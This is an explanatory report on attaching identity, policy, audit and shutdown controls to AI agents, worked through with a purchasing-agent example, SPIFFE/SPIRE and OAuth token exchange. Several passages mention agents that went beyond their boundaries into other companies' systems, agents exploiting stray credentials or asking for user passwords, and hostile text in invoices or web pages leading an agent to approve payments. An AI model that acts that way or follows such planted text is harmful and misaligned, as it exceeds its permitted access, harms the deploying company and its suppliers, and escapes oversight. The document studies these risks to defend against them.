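# Controls attached to AI agents at origination: identity, policy, audit and shutdown

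## What an AI agent is made of and when controls can be attached

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps, for a person or an organisation. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about an invoice, an agent can look up the order behind it, check the supplier and approve the payment. Since those actions have effects in the world, the organisation that uses an agent (its deployer) has reason to set up some controls before the agent first acts. Origination is the point when someone builds, registers or launches an agent, or when another agent starts it.

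Four controls can be in place by then. An identity establishes which agent is acting, and for whom. A policy determines whether the agent may take an action before that action takes effect. An audit record shows what the agent did. A shutdown mechanism, often called a kill switch, halts the agent and ends its access.

### One invoice, from instruction to payment

Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent. The head of purchasing owns the agent and is also its principal, the party under whose authority it acts. The agent may approve supplier invoices up to $10,000 and must pass anything larger to the head of purchasing. It has five tools, which let it read the invoice mailbox, search purchase orders, look up a supplier's file, submit an approval to the payment system, and start a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the task. The sub-agent checks suppliers, so it needs to read the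 supplier's file and search public company registers, but it has no reason to approve anything.

When an invoice for $8,400 arrives, the harness, which is the software that turns a model into an agent, has already loaded the agent's standing instructions and list of tools. It now gathers the context, meaning everything the model will see on this turn, and sends it to the model. The model returns only text, in this case a request in a fixed format to search the purchase orders for the number on the invoice. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a finished answer instead of another tool request. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes this loop phase by phase for one harness, including a check after each tool result on whether the context has grown too long and needs compressing.

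On the next turn the model requests a sub-agent to check the supplier. The sub-agent runs its own loop, finds that the supplier exists and that the bank details match the file, and reports this in two lines. The model then requests the approval tool and fills in the invoice number, amount and bank account, but no money has moved yet. The tool sends the approval to the payment system with a credential, data such as a token or key that proves the sender's identity or permissions. The payment system checks the credential and schedules the payment.

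An agent's processes run in an environment called the runtime, which might be a container or a virtual machine. The runtime determines which files and network addresses those processes can reach. It can also hold the agent's credential and add it to outgoing requests, so that the credential never enters the model's context.

Writers divide these parts up differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four: model, harness, tools and environment. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists only the model and the harness, which it defines as all code and configuration outside the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) illustrates the distinction by quoting the documentation of Anthropic's coding agent, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The two-part scheme uses "harness" for both the loop that steers the agent and the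 barriers that confine it. These need to be separated for the purpose of control.

### Shaping what an agent tries, limiting what it can do

The company's developers could put the $10,000 limit at several points in that chain. They could write it into the agent's instructions, add code to the harness to reject larger approvals, or have the runtime or the payment system refuse any larger approval that arrives with this agent's credential.

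NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* distinguishes behavioural controls, which shape what an agent tries to do, from infrastructure controls, which limit what it can do regardless of the text the model produces. An instruction is a behavioural control, and a refusal by the payment system is an infrastructure control. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction. Because models are probabilistic, training and prompts affect only what an agent tends to do, while the environment can set a hard limit on what it can reach. For example, a credential that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whether through an attacker, a careless user or a model taking a shortcut.

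The harness is harder to classify because its code, unlike a prompt, can give the same answer every time, as when it compares an amount with 10,000. NVIDIA nonetheless puts harness logic on the behavioural side, largely because developers can modify a harness freely. In some harnesses, anyone building on them can replace the plugins that provide core behaviours, so the harness is poorly suited to guaranteeing that it won't be modified. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) adds that a check inside the agent's own process fails when the process fails, and that the team that changes the agent also changes the check, in the same release and under the same deadline. This seems right for the payment limit. A harness rule is still useful because it catches honest mistakes early and with little effort, but the company shouldn't rely on it to enforce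 the limit.

NVIDIA develops a runtime called OpenShell, so it has a commercial interest in where the boundary goes. Its argument has some independent support from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents that had gone beyond their intended boundaries, in some cases into other companies' systems. As NVIDIA notes, those agents were running with reduced model safeguards, so the incidents show what happens when behavioural controls are weak more than how often agents cross boundaries in ordinary use.

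Infrastructure controls can also miss risks that are spread across several actions. A limit of $10,000 per invoice does not stop a $24,000 bill that reaches the agent as three invoices of $8,000. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes the general risk that a sequence of individually permitted actions can change a business process in a way nobody authorised. A policy could add up invoices by supplier, but it would still cover only the patterns its author had thought of. A model may flag three identical invoices as odd and pause for confirmation even when no written rule covers them. The company needs both kinds of control, and it should use infrastructure to enforce the limits whose breach it could not tolerate.

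### The moments of origination

The first stage is training and releasing the model, when only its developer can attach controls. These controls take the form of dispositions trained into the model. Anthropic, for example, constructs training scenarios with ambiguous instructions and reinforces pausing over making assumptions. In its study of agent use, Claude checked in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupted only slightly more often. Because many agents use the same model, controls attached at this stage can't be specific to this purchasing agent or its $10,000 limit.

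The agent's builder picks the model, writes the instructions and chooses the tools. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines what the model sees, where the agent's state is kept, when validation runs and when execution may stop. Leaving out a tool is one of the simplest controls. An agent that can read invoices but has no approval tool cannot approve them, unless another tool, such as a command line, gives it a different route to the payment system.

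Registration adds the agent to the organisation's records. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about small and medium-sized companies, proposes a minimum set of governance measures that includes an agent register, a business owner and a technical owner, a purpose statement, a risk classification, a permission model, an audit trail and a kill switch. A register entry is useful because other systems can refer to it and because it names someone responsible when the agent has to be stopped, but it does not restrain the agent by itself.

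At launch the agent becomes a running process, and the infrastructure controls can take effect. NVIDIA argues that the runtime and its policy should start first, and the harness should then start inside the runtime. If the harness is already running and the runtime is just another tool it can call, the agent can decline to call it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, when the agent's process starts, a helper process beside it (a "sidecar") obtains a credential that expires within minutes. The identity service issues this credential based on properties the agent cannot choose, such as where it is running.

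Starting a sub-agent is also an origination, but no person need be present. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, notes that some systems create sub-agents autonomously. In NVIDIA's design, the runtime gives each sub-agent a child runtime with a ceiling it cannot exceed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks for identifiers that distinguish each running copy, so that investigators can tell apart the actions of otherwise identical agents. If the supplier checker reused the purchasing agent's credential, a hostile instruction on a supplier's web page might lead it to approve an invoice, and the payment system could not identify which agent had approved it.

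For the purchasing agent, a careful company might arrange things like this:

| Moment | Who acts | What the agent gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and release | The model's developer | A tendency to stop and ask when instructions are unclear |
| Building | The company's developers | Instructions, five tools, a rule that sends larger invoices to the head of purchasing |
| Registration | The head of purchasing and the IT department | An entry with its owner, its purpose, the $10,000 limit and the people who may stop it |
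| Launch | The runtime | An identifier for this running copy, a short-lived credential, an enforced limit, a log, a stop switch |
| Start of the sub-agent | The purchasing agent, through the runtime | For the supplier checker: its own identifier, read-only access, no approval tool |

The company cannot settle everything at launch, because a decision made then goes out of date. The control it attaches at launch should be a check that runs on every action. The six agencies' guidance describes a scenario very close to this one. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted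 agent took every action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners trace this kind of failure partly to permissions that a system evaluates only once, at start-up, which leaves a stale "allow" for an attacker to use.

### Why controls for staff and software fit badly

Organisations already have directories of employees, access rules and logs. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work at Aurite AI, a company that builds a control system for agents, give three reasons why an agent can't just have an account like an employee's.

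An agent may exist for only one task, whereas an employee stays for years and a conventional software service runs for months. The supplier checker, for example, might last forty seconds. If a person has to register each agent before it acts, people will either skip the step or find it so slow that they run agents outside the system. The usual workaround is to lend the agent an employee's login, but then every log records the agent's actions as the employee's. *The Integrator Advantage* cites a finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that 68% of surveyed organisations cannot clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents. Another shortcut is to give the agent a permanent key, which still works after the agent has gone.

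AI agents also choose their own actions. A reader of an ordinary program's code can list every call it might make, but the purchasing agent's approval of $8,400 to a particular bank account was on no such list until the model composed it. Controls on routes and destinations are too coarse for this, because a network rule that lets the agent reach the payment system doesn't limit which payments it may make. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to grant an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment.

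Organisations also often discover agents only after they have been created, because anyone who can call a model over the internet can make one. TechInformed reported on an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. This is the most damaging of the three differences to the idea of controls at origination, because an agent that nobody registered and that started outside any managed runtime received none of those controls.

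Oswal and Cadeddu derive five "primitives" from these differences, which partly overlap with the four controls. Identity is on both lists. Their "governance" covers both policy and the kill switch. Their "attestation" is a signed record of decisions that outsiders can verify, though in most security writing the word means signed evidence about what software is running and where. They add discovery, which means finding agents that never present themselves, and supply chain, which concerns what an agent is made of and whether that has changed. The case for including supply chain is good, because if someone swaps a component of the purchasing agent for a compromised version, or rewrites the description of a tool that the model reads, the agent will still authenticate correctly, request permitted actions and leave an accurate log.

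It is hard to say how much of this works in practice, because the system runs only in a small number of private pilots and Oswal and Cadeddu claim no measured outcomes. The system records attempts at actions that no policy defines, but it never calls the code library written to search for unknown agents, so it does not yet deal with the most damaging of the three differences. They report failures, including a component that verified nothing for fifty days while reporting itself ready. They also acknowledge that every action waits for a policy decision, every agent needs its sidecar, and an outage of the control system stops every agent under it. They recommend simple checks inside the agent's own process when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, stays within one organisation, and no one will have to prove its conduct to an outsider. The purchasing agent has a short list of tools,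 but it does not meet the other two conditions, because it deals with suppliers, and auditors will one day ask about its payments.

NIST's *Back to the Future* describes the same facts with less alarm. Shared logins, permanent keys and overly broad access have troubled identity management for decades, and NIST holds that controls for agents should build on existing standards. The two positions overlap. Oswal and Cadeddu also start from an existing standard for identifying software, and NIST accepts that agents can try unexpected routes to a goal and may exploit stray credentials they find. Both want each agent to have its own identity, distinct from that of the person it works for. NIST is less confident about consumers' agents, because a business that receives an order from one has little or no control over how the agent got its identity and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

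## Giving an agent an identity when it is created

An agent's identity consists of a unique name (its identifier) and a way for others to check that the agent using the name is the right one. Companies in a hurry often skip creating an identity and give the agent an existing account. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines how this could go wrong for an agent much like the purchasing agent. A team on a tight deadline connects a procurement assistant to the ordering system through an existing service account (a login meant for software) with broad procurement permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceeded the agent's authority, contracts renewed at outdated prices, and supplier bank details that the agent changed during a data "fix". Nobody is recorded as the agent's sponsor, and the evidence is a mixture of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool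 logs.

If the agent had had its own identity, the company could have given it narrower permissions than the borrowed account had, and investigators could have separated its orders from the account's other activity. A separate identity would not have stopped the agent from placing bad orders.

### How a company issues the identity

The process starts with the register entry, which names the agent's owner and states its purpose. SpruceID, a digital identity company that commented on NIST's plans, recommends giving the agent a stable identity tied to the organisation and temporary permissions that cover a single task. A company could then cut its purchasing agent's spending limit from $10,000 to $5,000 during an audit, and the agent would still appear under the same name in the logs.

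The agent then needs an identifier. Many organisations already name their software with SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, and Booth and colleagues list it as one way to identify agents. A SPIFFE ID is a short piece of text made up of a trust domain, which stands for the organisation or environment that issues the ID, and a path to the particular piece of software. The purchasing agent's ID might be the company's domain followed by "purchasing/invoice-agent". The ID isn't secret and anyone can copy it, so the agent also needs a way to prove that the ID is its own.

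That proof is hard to arrange for a process that has just started, because it has no credential yet and giving it a starting password would create another secret to protect. SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, solves this by checking the process from outside. First the machine proves its identity to the SPIRE server, for example with a document about the virtual machine that the cloud provider has signed. A small SPIRE program on the machine then waits for local processes to request an identity. (SPIRE calls this program an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) When the purchasing agent's process makes a request, the program checks with the operating system which user account the process runs under, and it can check with the container software which image the process started from. It compares the results with entries that an administrator made at registration, without using anything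 the model writes. If they match an entry, the process receives the identity in that entry.

The check is only as strict as the properties listed in the entry. If the administrator listed only a user account, every process under that account can obtain the agent's identity. Someone who controls the operating system can also give SPIRE false answers. Evidence from the hardware can reduce this weakness.

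Once the process has passed, SPIRE issues the credential, usually a certificate signed by the issuer that contains the SPIFFE ID, an expiry time and a public key. The process also gets the matching private key, which it must keep secret. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and SPIRE replaces it after about half that time. An administrator can end the agent's identity by deleting its entry. SPIRE then stops issuing certificates to the agent, and the last one soon expires.

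An hour is far too long for a credential issued to the supplier checker, which runs for forty seconds, so the company should set a lifetime of a few minutes. NIST observes that organisations commonly deploy short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials need to be short-lived too.

To retire an agent, a company has to stop its process and remove any accounts or permissions that other systems still hold in its name. Booth and colleagues suggest doing this with SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard that automates creating, updating and removing identities across many systems. The company should keep the retired identifier on record and never reassign it, since an auditor may ask about one of the agent's payments years later.

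### What a key pair proves that an API key does not

Many developers connect agents to services with an API key, a long string of characters. NIST points out that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. Keys also tend to end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. If three programs at the company share one key, the payment system cannot distinguish them from one another or from someone who stole the key.

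With a certificate, the private key never crosses the network. When the purchasing agent opens a connection, its process uses the private key to sign data unique to that connection. The payment system checks this signature with the public key in the certificate, then checks the issuer's signature on the certificate. Someone who recorded the exchange could not reuse it, because the next connection will involve different data. These checks establish that the caller holds the private key and that the issuer matched the holder to the entry for the invoice agent within the last hour.

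An attacker can still steal such an identity by copying the private key, which works until the certificate expires. SPIFFE also offers a token for cases where certificates are impractical, and a service will accept that token from whoever presents it, much like an API key. The token is safer than a permanent key because it expires quickly and names the service it is for. NIST recommends adding methods such as Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to a private key that the sender must prove it holds.

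Even perfect proof of an agent's identity does little to show whether its request is sensible. If hostile text in an invoice causes the model to pay the wrong account, the approval will still go out under a valid certificate. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the web's new identity layer for agents to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that, conversely, a service can establish that an agent has the authority to do something without learning which person gave it that authority.

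### IDs that other organisations can use

SPIFFE is easiest to use inside one organisation, where every service trusts the same issuer. But a supplier outside the organisation that receives a query from the purchasing agent may want to know who operates the agent, whether it has caused trouble elsewhere, and whom to contact if it malfunctions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID that would carry this information between organisations. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular aircraft and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history.

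Each ID would refer to an instance of an AI system, which in simple cases means one user's session and its history. All instances of the system share one part of the ID, and the other part is unique to the instance. The ID also contains or links to attributes, which are any information that might help others decide how to deal with the agent. For a basic version, Chan and colleagues suggest a system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. The supplier checker's ID would therefore lead back to the purchasing agent.

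They assign IDs to instances because two sessions with the same system can behave very differently, for example when an attacker has hijacked one of them. An API key usually identifies a user or device instead of an instance, and works at only one service. Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts spamming several online forums. Each forum can cancel its own key, but none can tell that the others are dealing with the same agent. If the agent had presented one ID everywhere, its deployer would receive several complaints about the same instance and could shut it down.

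An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, and digital signatures guard against forgery. To stop the reuse of a genuine ID, Chan and colleagues suggest binding it to the agent's outputs, as the C2PA standard binds a statement of origin to an image. A properly signed ID may still contain wrong information. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

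Chan and colleagues use imagined scenarios to argue for these IDs, and their claims are fairly modest. In one scenario, the police follow linked IDs from several sub-agents to the person who set up a telephone scam. This would be faster than tracing internet addresses, but the IDs might not let the police do anything they couldn't already do, and the scammer could choose a deployer that issues no IDs. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments in settings where agents move money or contact people. Services could slow down agents without IDs but still let them in. The purchasing agent is a reasonable candidate for such an experiment because it moves money.

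### Legal identity and certified properties

If an order goes unpaid, the supplier cannot work out whom to sue from the agent's name and incident history. An agent has no legal standing of its own, so someone else must be legally responsible for it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use "identity binding" to mean checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to car registration, which connects a vehicle to its driver through a number plate and a registry.

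Binding would give the supplier evidence that the purchasing agent placed an order on the manufacturer's behalf. If the order was bad, the employee who used the agent, a manager who reviewed its actions and the company itself could each bear some responsibility. Binding helps mainly by identifying them, but it does not settle who is to blame.

The same paper proposes certifying claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has and how it handles confidential information. A deployer or an outside auditor would sign the claim. Anyone dealing with the agent would need to verify the claim and confirm that it applies to that particular agent, and somebody would have to withdraw the certificate when the claim stopped being true.

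A certificate's value depends on who issues it and what it covers. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. A 2009 study found that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A seal that anyone can get is most attractive to businesses that have trouble earning trust in other ways, and the same could easily happen with agents. Nobody can currently verify some claims, such as a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule. The supplier should give more weight to a narrow claim that an auditor can test, such as that the agent has no tool for changing bank details.

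### When an agent changes, splits or remembers

All of these schemes assume that people can agree on which agent an identifier refers to. The 2024 paper discusses several cases where this is unclear and tentatively proposes a rule for each.

| What happens | Identifier proposed by Chan and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| A user reloads a saved session | The original identifier |
| A session splits into two branches | A new identifier for each branch, with links to the original |
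| A user combines several instances into one | A new identifier, with possible links to the parts |
| A user fine-tunes the system (trains it further) | A new system part, with a link to the old one |

Suppose the company switches the purchasing agent to a newer model in March and rewrites its instructions in April. If the agent calls the model over the internet, its SPIRE identity may stay the same after the switch, because the process on the company's own machine still matches its SPIRE entry. Chan and colleagues would change the part of the identifier that denotes the system when the underlying model changes. They list the instructions among the attributes, so the April rewrite would change the information attached to the identifier but could leave the identifier itself unchanged.

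This is a weak point, because new instructions can alter an agent's conduct as much as a new model can. Yet if the name changed with every edit, the head of purchasing would struggle to follow the agent through a year of logs. It would be better to give the agent a stable name and separately record the exact model version, instructions and tools it had at each moment. Each certificate would apply to one recorded combination and lapse when any part of it changed. Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or last only for a task. This case suggests that a company needs some of each.

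On a busy day the company might run two copies of the purchasing agent, and both might approve the same $8,400 invoice. If the copies share an identity, the payment records will show two approvals under one name, but not whether one copy approved the invoice twice or each approved it once. Companies often let identical copies of an ordinary service share a SPIFFE ID, which usually does little harm because the copies are interchangeable. Copies of an agent are less interchangeable because each has its own context, and one may have read a hostile invoice. The company can avoid the problem by giving each copy its own path under the agent's name.

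Standards bodies are still working on the distinction between a piece of software and one running copy of it. It came up at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan reports that participants discussed the identifiers used in OAuth, a standard for granting access, and that the field has not always been precise about which of the two such an identifier refers to.

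Memory causes a different difficulty. The purchasing agent might start a new session each morning and read notes it saved the day before. The working definition in *IDs for AI Systems* leaves memory out, so each session would count as a new instance even though any false information in the notes carries over. Chan and colleagues separate instances because events in one session normally do not affect another, and shared notes break that condition. They would keep the old ID for a reloaded session because its earlier incidents may help explain its later behaviour, and the same is true of an agent with memory. The company could therefore use one long-lived identifier for the agent and its memory, and add a new instance identifier each morning.

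Users can easily evade links between sessions by copying the text of an old session into a new one. A deployer could look for such copying by comparing a user's inputs, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive check may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

### NIST's work in 2026

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products, runs the US government's main project on these questions. In the concept paper that opened the project for comment from 5 February to 2 April, Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must include, whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

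The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The response from 1Password, which sells password management, treats agent identity as a set of problems, including identification, attestation, enrolment and authentication (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026, *NIST and AI agents*). This is close to the sequence that SPIRE follows. Kotz reports that two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did. Persona (2026) wants every chain of authority to begin with a verified human or organisation. Persona sells identity verification, so it would benefit from such a rule, but its reasoning is sound, because if the first identity in the chain is false, every later check relies on a false identity. The extra verification would matter most for agents that belong to strangers, since the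 manufacturer already knows who its head of purchasing is.

In August, NIST published *Back to the Future*, which draws on those comments. It is especially critical of people who let an agent use their login. Financial transactions need non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents the person responsible from later denying what they did. If a purchasing agent logs in as the head of purchasing, that person might take the blame for a payment they never saw or deny one they approved, and the records would not help settle which had happened. Running an agent on an employee's computer, under the employee's account, creates the same problem.

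An agent can also obtain a user's password partway through a task. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a feature for asking the user for more information, which is useful when instructions are unclear. But an agent could use it to request a password and then act as the user. NIST notes that the protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information.

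*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth (2026) and three co-authors, was published on 27 October as the second post in the series and covers design principles. According to the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper used "AI", but the project is the same. In November the demonstration was still being planned, so organisations had NIST's advice on which standards to use but no tested example of those standards working together for agents.

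*US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, called for agents to have a digital "birth certificate". Cossa said the government did not yet have a unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies. The register entry is like a birth certificate because it records where an agent came from and who is responsible for it. But a birth certificate can't prove that the person holding it is the person it names, so an agent also needs a private key and a current credential to prove its identity.

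### The privacy objection

Flanagan's main worry about identifying agents is the privacy of the people who use them. An agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history, because they may include what the person wants and under what conditions. An airline learns little from a visit to its website, but it could learn a great deal from an agent that asks for a flight suited to a particular medical condition, below a certain price, in time for a job interview that the traveller's employer must not find out about. No single service needs all of this, but if the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, services could combine what each has seen, as advertisers do with tracking cookies.

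Chan and colleagues discuss this risk in both papers. A random identifier reveals nothing by itself, but the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its user. The deployer may also keep a database linking IDs to user accounts, which thieves could steal and governments could demand. The 2025 paper adds that reduced anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and endanger people's safety. Refusing an ID would not always be practical, because useful services might exclude agents without one.

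An agent can be bound to a person without publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when there is good reason, much as internet providers disclose customer information in criminal investigations. Otherwise, the ID might confirm only that a real person is responsible for the agent. An agent could also show a different identifier to each service, as some login systems do for people.

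These protections work against some of the reasons for having IDs. If an agent shows each forum a different identifier, the forums cannot tell that the same agent is spamming all of them. An intermediary could link the identifiers, but then it would hold the records that worry Flanagan.

Most of the objection does not apply to a company's agent. The supplier needs to know that the manufacturer is responsible for an order, but the name of the head of purchasing can stay in the manufacturer's own register. For an individual's agent, binding seems justified when the agent makes a large payment, because someone may need to recover the money. It is much harder to justify when the agent is looking for affordable housing or reading about an illness.

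### Agents that log in as their users

The company behind the purchasing agent can keep a register and run an issuing service. Someone who asks an assistant to buy a birthday present usually has neither, and the quickest way to let the assistant use a shop is to give it their password. The shop then sees an ordinary customer. It can charge the right account, but it can't tell whether the customer chose the item or the agent misunderstood the request, and it can't block the agent without locking out the customer.

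Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the NIST project's first phase, though later phases may include public-facing and individual agents. The FIDO (Fast Identity Online) standards group is exploring ways to give agents their own login credentials, bound to the user's identity. NIST describes this work as early-stage and expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

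Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that automated the issuing of website certificates, may offer a precedent. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a similar service could issue IDs to people who run their own agents. A shop could use such an ID to recognise a returning agent. It could learn much less about the agent's software from the ID, because the user controls the computer running the agent and the shop has no particular reason to trust the information that computer sends about itself.

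Services could encourage people to use these IDs by giving identified agents faster access or simpler interfaces, but some may prefer not to. Flanagan notes that an agent threatens some businesses if it compares prices and buys something without its user seeing an advertisement. If shops use IDs to turn such agents away, customers will have a good reason to keep sharing their passwords with agents, even when a safer method is available.

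## Delegating authority to agents and sub-agents

A customer who gives an agent a password lets it do everything the account can do. With OAuth, the account owner instead approves a particular kind of access, and the agent receives an access token, a credential that permits only that access. An authorization server issues the tokens, and in a company this server is often part of the system that handles employees' logins.

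*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person should delegate authority to an agent. The purchasing agent sends the head of purchasing to the authorization server's web page. The head of purchasing logs in, reads what access the agent has requested and approves it. The server then sends the agent a short code. The agent proves its identity with the credential it received at launch and trades the code for an access token. The agent never sees the password, and the token names both the agent and the person it acts for. Kasselman and colleagues also require developers to keep the agent's credentials away from the model.

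### Acting for someone and acting as someone

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If an AI purchasing agent impersonates the head of purchasing, its token identifies only the head of purchasing, and the payment system cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for the head of purchasing.

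Under impersonation, the server can restrict the token to one service or to a few minutes, but the payment system cannot treat the agent differently from the person. If the head of purchasing may approve invoices up to $100,000, an agent impersonating that person gets the same limit unless something else holds it to $10,000. Under delegation, the payment system can apply the lower limit whenever a token names the agent.

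Many companies give an agent a person's login instead of a token, which is the crudest form of impersonation. The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards, and its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) gives examples from foundation members. At private equity firms, AI assistants read files and email under partners' logins during reviews of possible acquisitions. At insurers, agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. The members named no companies, so it is hard to say how common this is.

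### A token exchange, field by field

Suppose the purchasing agent holds the token issued when the head of purchasing gave approval, and now needs a token for the payment system. It asks the authorization server to exchange the first token for the second.

The subject token in this request identifies the party the agent represents, so the agent supplies the token it already holds. The actor token identifies the party that will act, so the agent supplies its own credential. The audience is the service where the agent will use the new token, in this case the payment system. The scope is what the agent wants to do there, such as "approve-invoices". The server, not the agent, sets the new token's lifetime and reports it in seconds, so a value of 300 means five minutes.

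The server checks both tokens and determines whether this agent may act for this person. The subject token can list who may do so. If the agent is allowed to, the server issues a token with the head of purchasing as the subject and the purchasing agent as the actor.

However, the actor token is optional, and without it the server can issue only an impersonation token. Even when the agent includes it, the server may issue a token that does not name both parties. A company that wants delegation therefore has to configure its server to require it.

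The agent should also request a separate token for each service. A single request for "read" and "approve" that named the payment system and the supplier database would cover both scopes at both services. That might let the agent approve changes to suppliers' bank details, which nobody intended.

The $10,000 limit is hard to express as a scope, which is a short label whose meaning each service defines. The company could create a scope called "approve-invoices-under-10000", but it would need a new one for every other limit. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets an agent describe the access it wants in structured fields, such as the action, the currency and the maximum amount. According to NIST, dissatisfaction with fixed, coarse scopes led to this extension. The payment system must still check each invoice against the limit.

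### A narrower grant for the sub-agent

When the purchasing agent starts the supplier checker, it could simply pass on its own tokens, but then the supplier checker could approve invoices. A second exchange avoids this. The purchasing agent obtains a token addressed to the supplier checker and hands it over. The supplier checker presents that token as the subject token, adds its own credential as the actor token, and requests permission to read the supplier database. The two agents might then hold these tokens:

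| Field | Purchasing agent's token | Supplier checker's token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Head of purchasing | Head of purchasing |
| Current actor | Purchasing agent | Supplier checker |
| Earlier actor | None | Purchasing agent |
| Audience | Payment system | Supplier database |
| Scope | Approve invoices | Read supplier files |
| Lifetime | Five minutes | One minute |

If the supplier checker started a third agent, the next token would list both earlier agents. This history can help an investigator, but Jones and colleagues forbid services from using it to decide whether to allow access. A service may base that decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields. The supplier database therefore could not refuse a request on the grounds that it had passed through an earlier agent that the database's owner distrusted.

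The supplier checker's grant follows the rule of attenuation, under which delegated authority can shrink at each step and never grow. Let K₀ be the set of actions the head of purchasing may take, K₁ the set for the purchasing agent, and K₂ the set for the supplier checker. The rule is:

K₂ ⊆ K₁ ⊆ K₀

Each set is contained in the one to its right. Reading a supplier's file belongs to all three sets. Approving an $8,400 invoice belongs to K₀ and K₁, and approving one for $24,000 belongs only to K₀. The same rule applies to time, so the supplier checker's permissions must not outlast the purchasing agent's.

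This means the purchasing agent must have permission to search public company registers because the supplier checker searches them, even though the purchasing agent has no tool for doing so. An agent that starts many specialised sub-agents needs every permission that any of them needs, which makes it the most valuable target for an attacker. The company could reduce the permissions the purchasing agent needs by having the head of purchasing delegate some directly to the supplier checker.

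Token exchange allows attenuation but does not guarantee it. Jones and colleagues leave the new token's permissions to the authorization server's policy. As Tallam points out, an agent could request and receive a wider scope than an earlier agent in the chain held. A well-configured server would refuse, but the service that receives the token has to trust that the server is well configured.

The exchange also doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the company cancels the purchasing agent's token, the supplier checker's token may keep working until it expires. The OpenID Foundation recommends that tokens for most agent operations last only minutes, but its members have seen tokens in production that lasted four months.

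### Building the subset rule into the system

Tallam's five-plane architecture, published in June 2026, enforces attenuation through how it represents authority. It treats the principal behind an action as an ordered chain of parties. Each link records who the party is, what permissions it held when it delegated, when it delegated and how long the delegation lasts. The delegating party signs the link, so an agent cannot widen its own permissions without invalidating a signature. The system rejects any link containing a permission the parent lacked as malformed, before it considers any policy.

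When the supplier checker proposes an action, the system discards expired permissions and computes those that every party in the chain holds:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂

It refuses the action if K* does not contain the necessary permission. When every link obeys the subset rule, K* equals the last set, K₂, so the calculation is a second safeguard in case some link received too many permissions.

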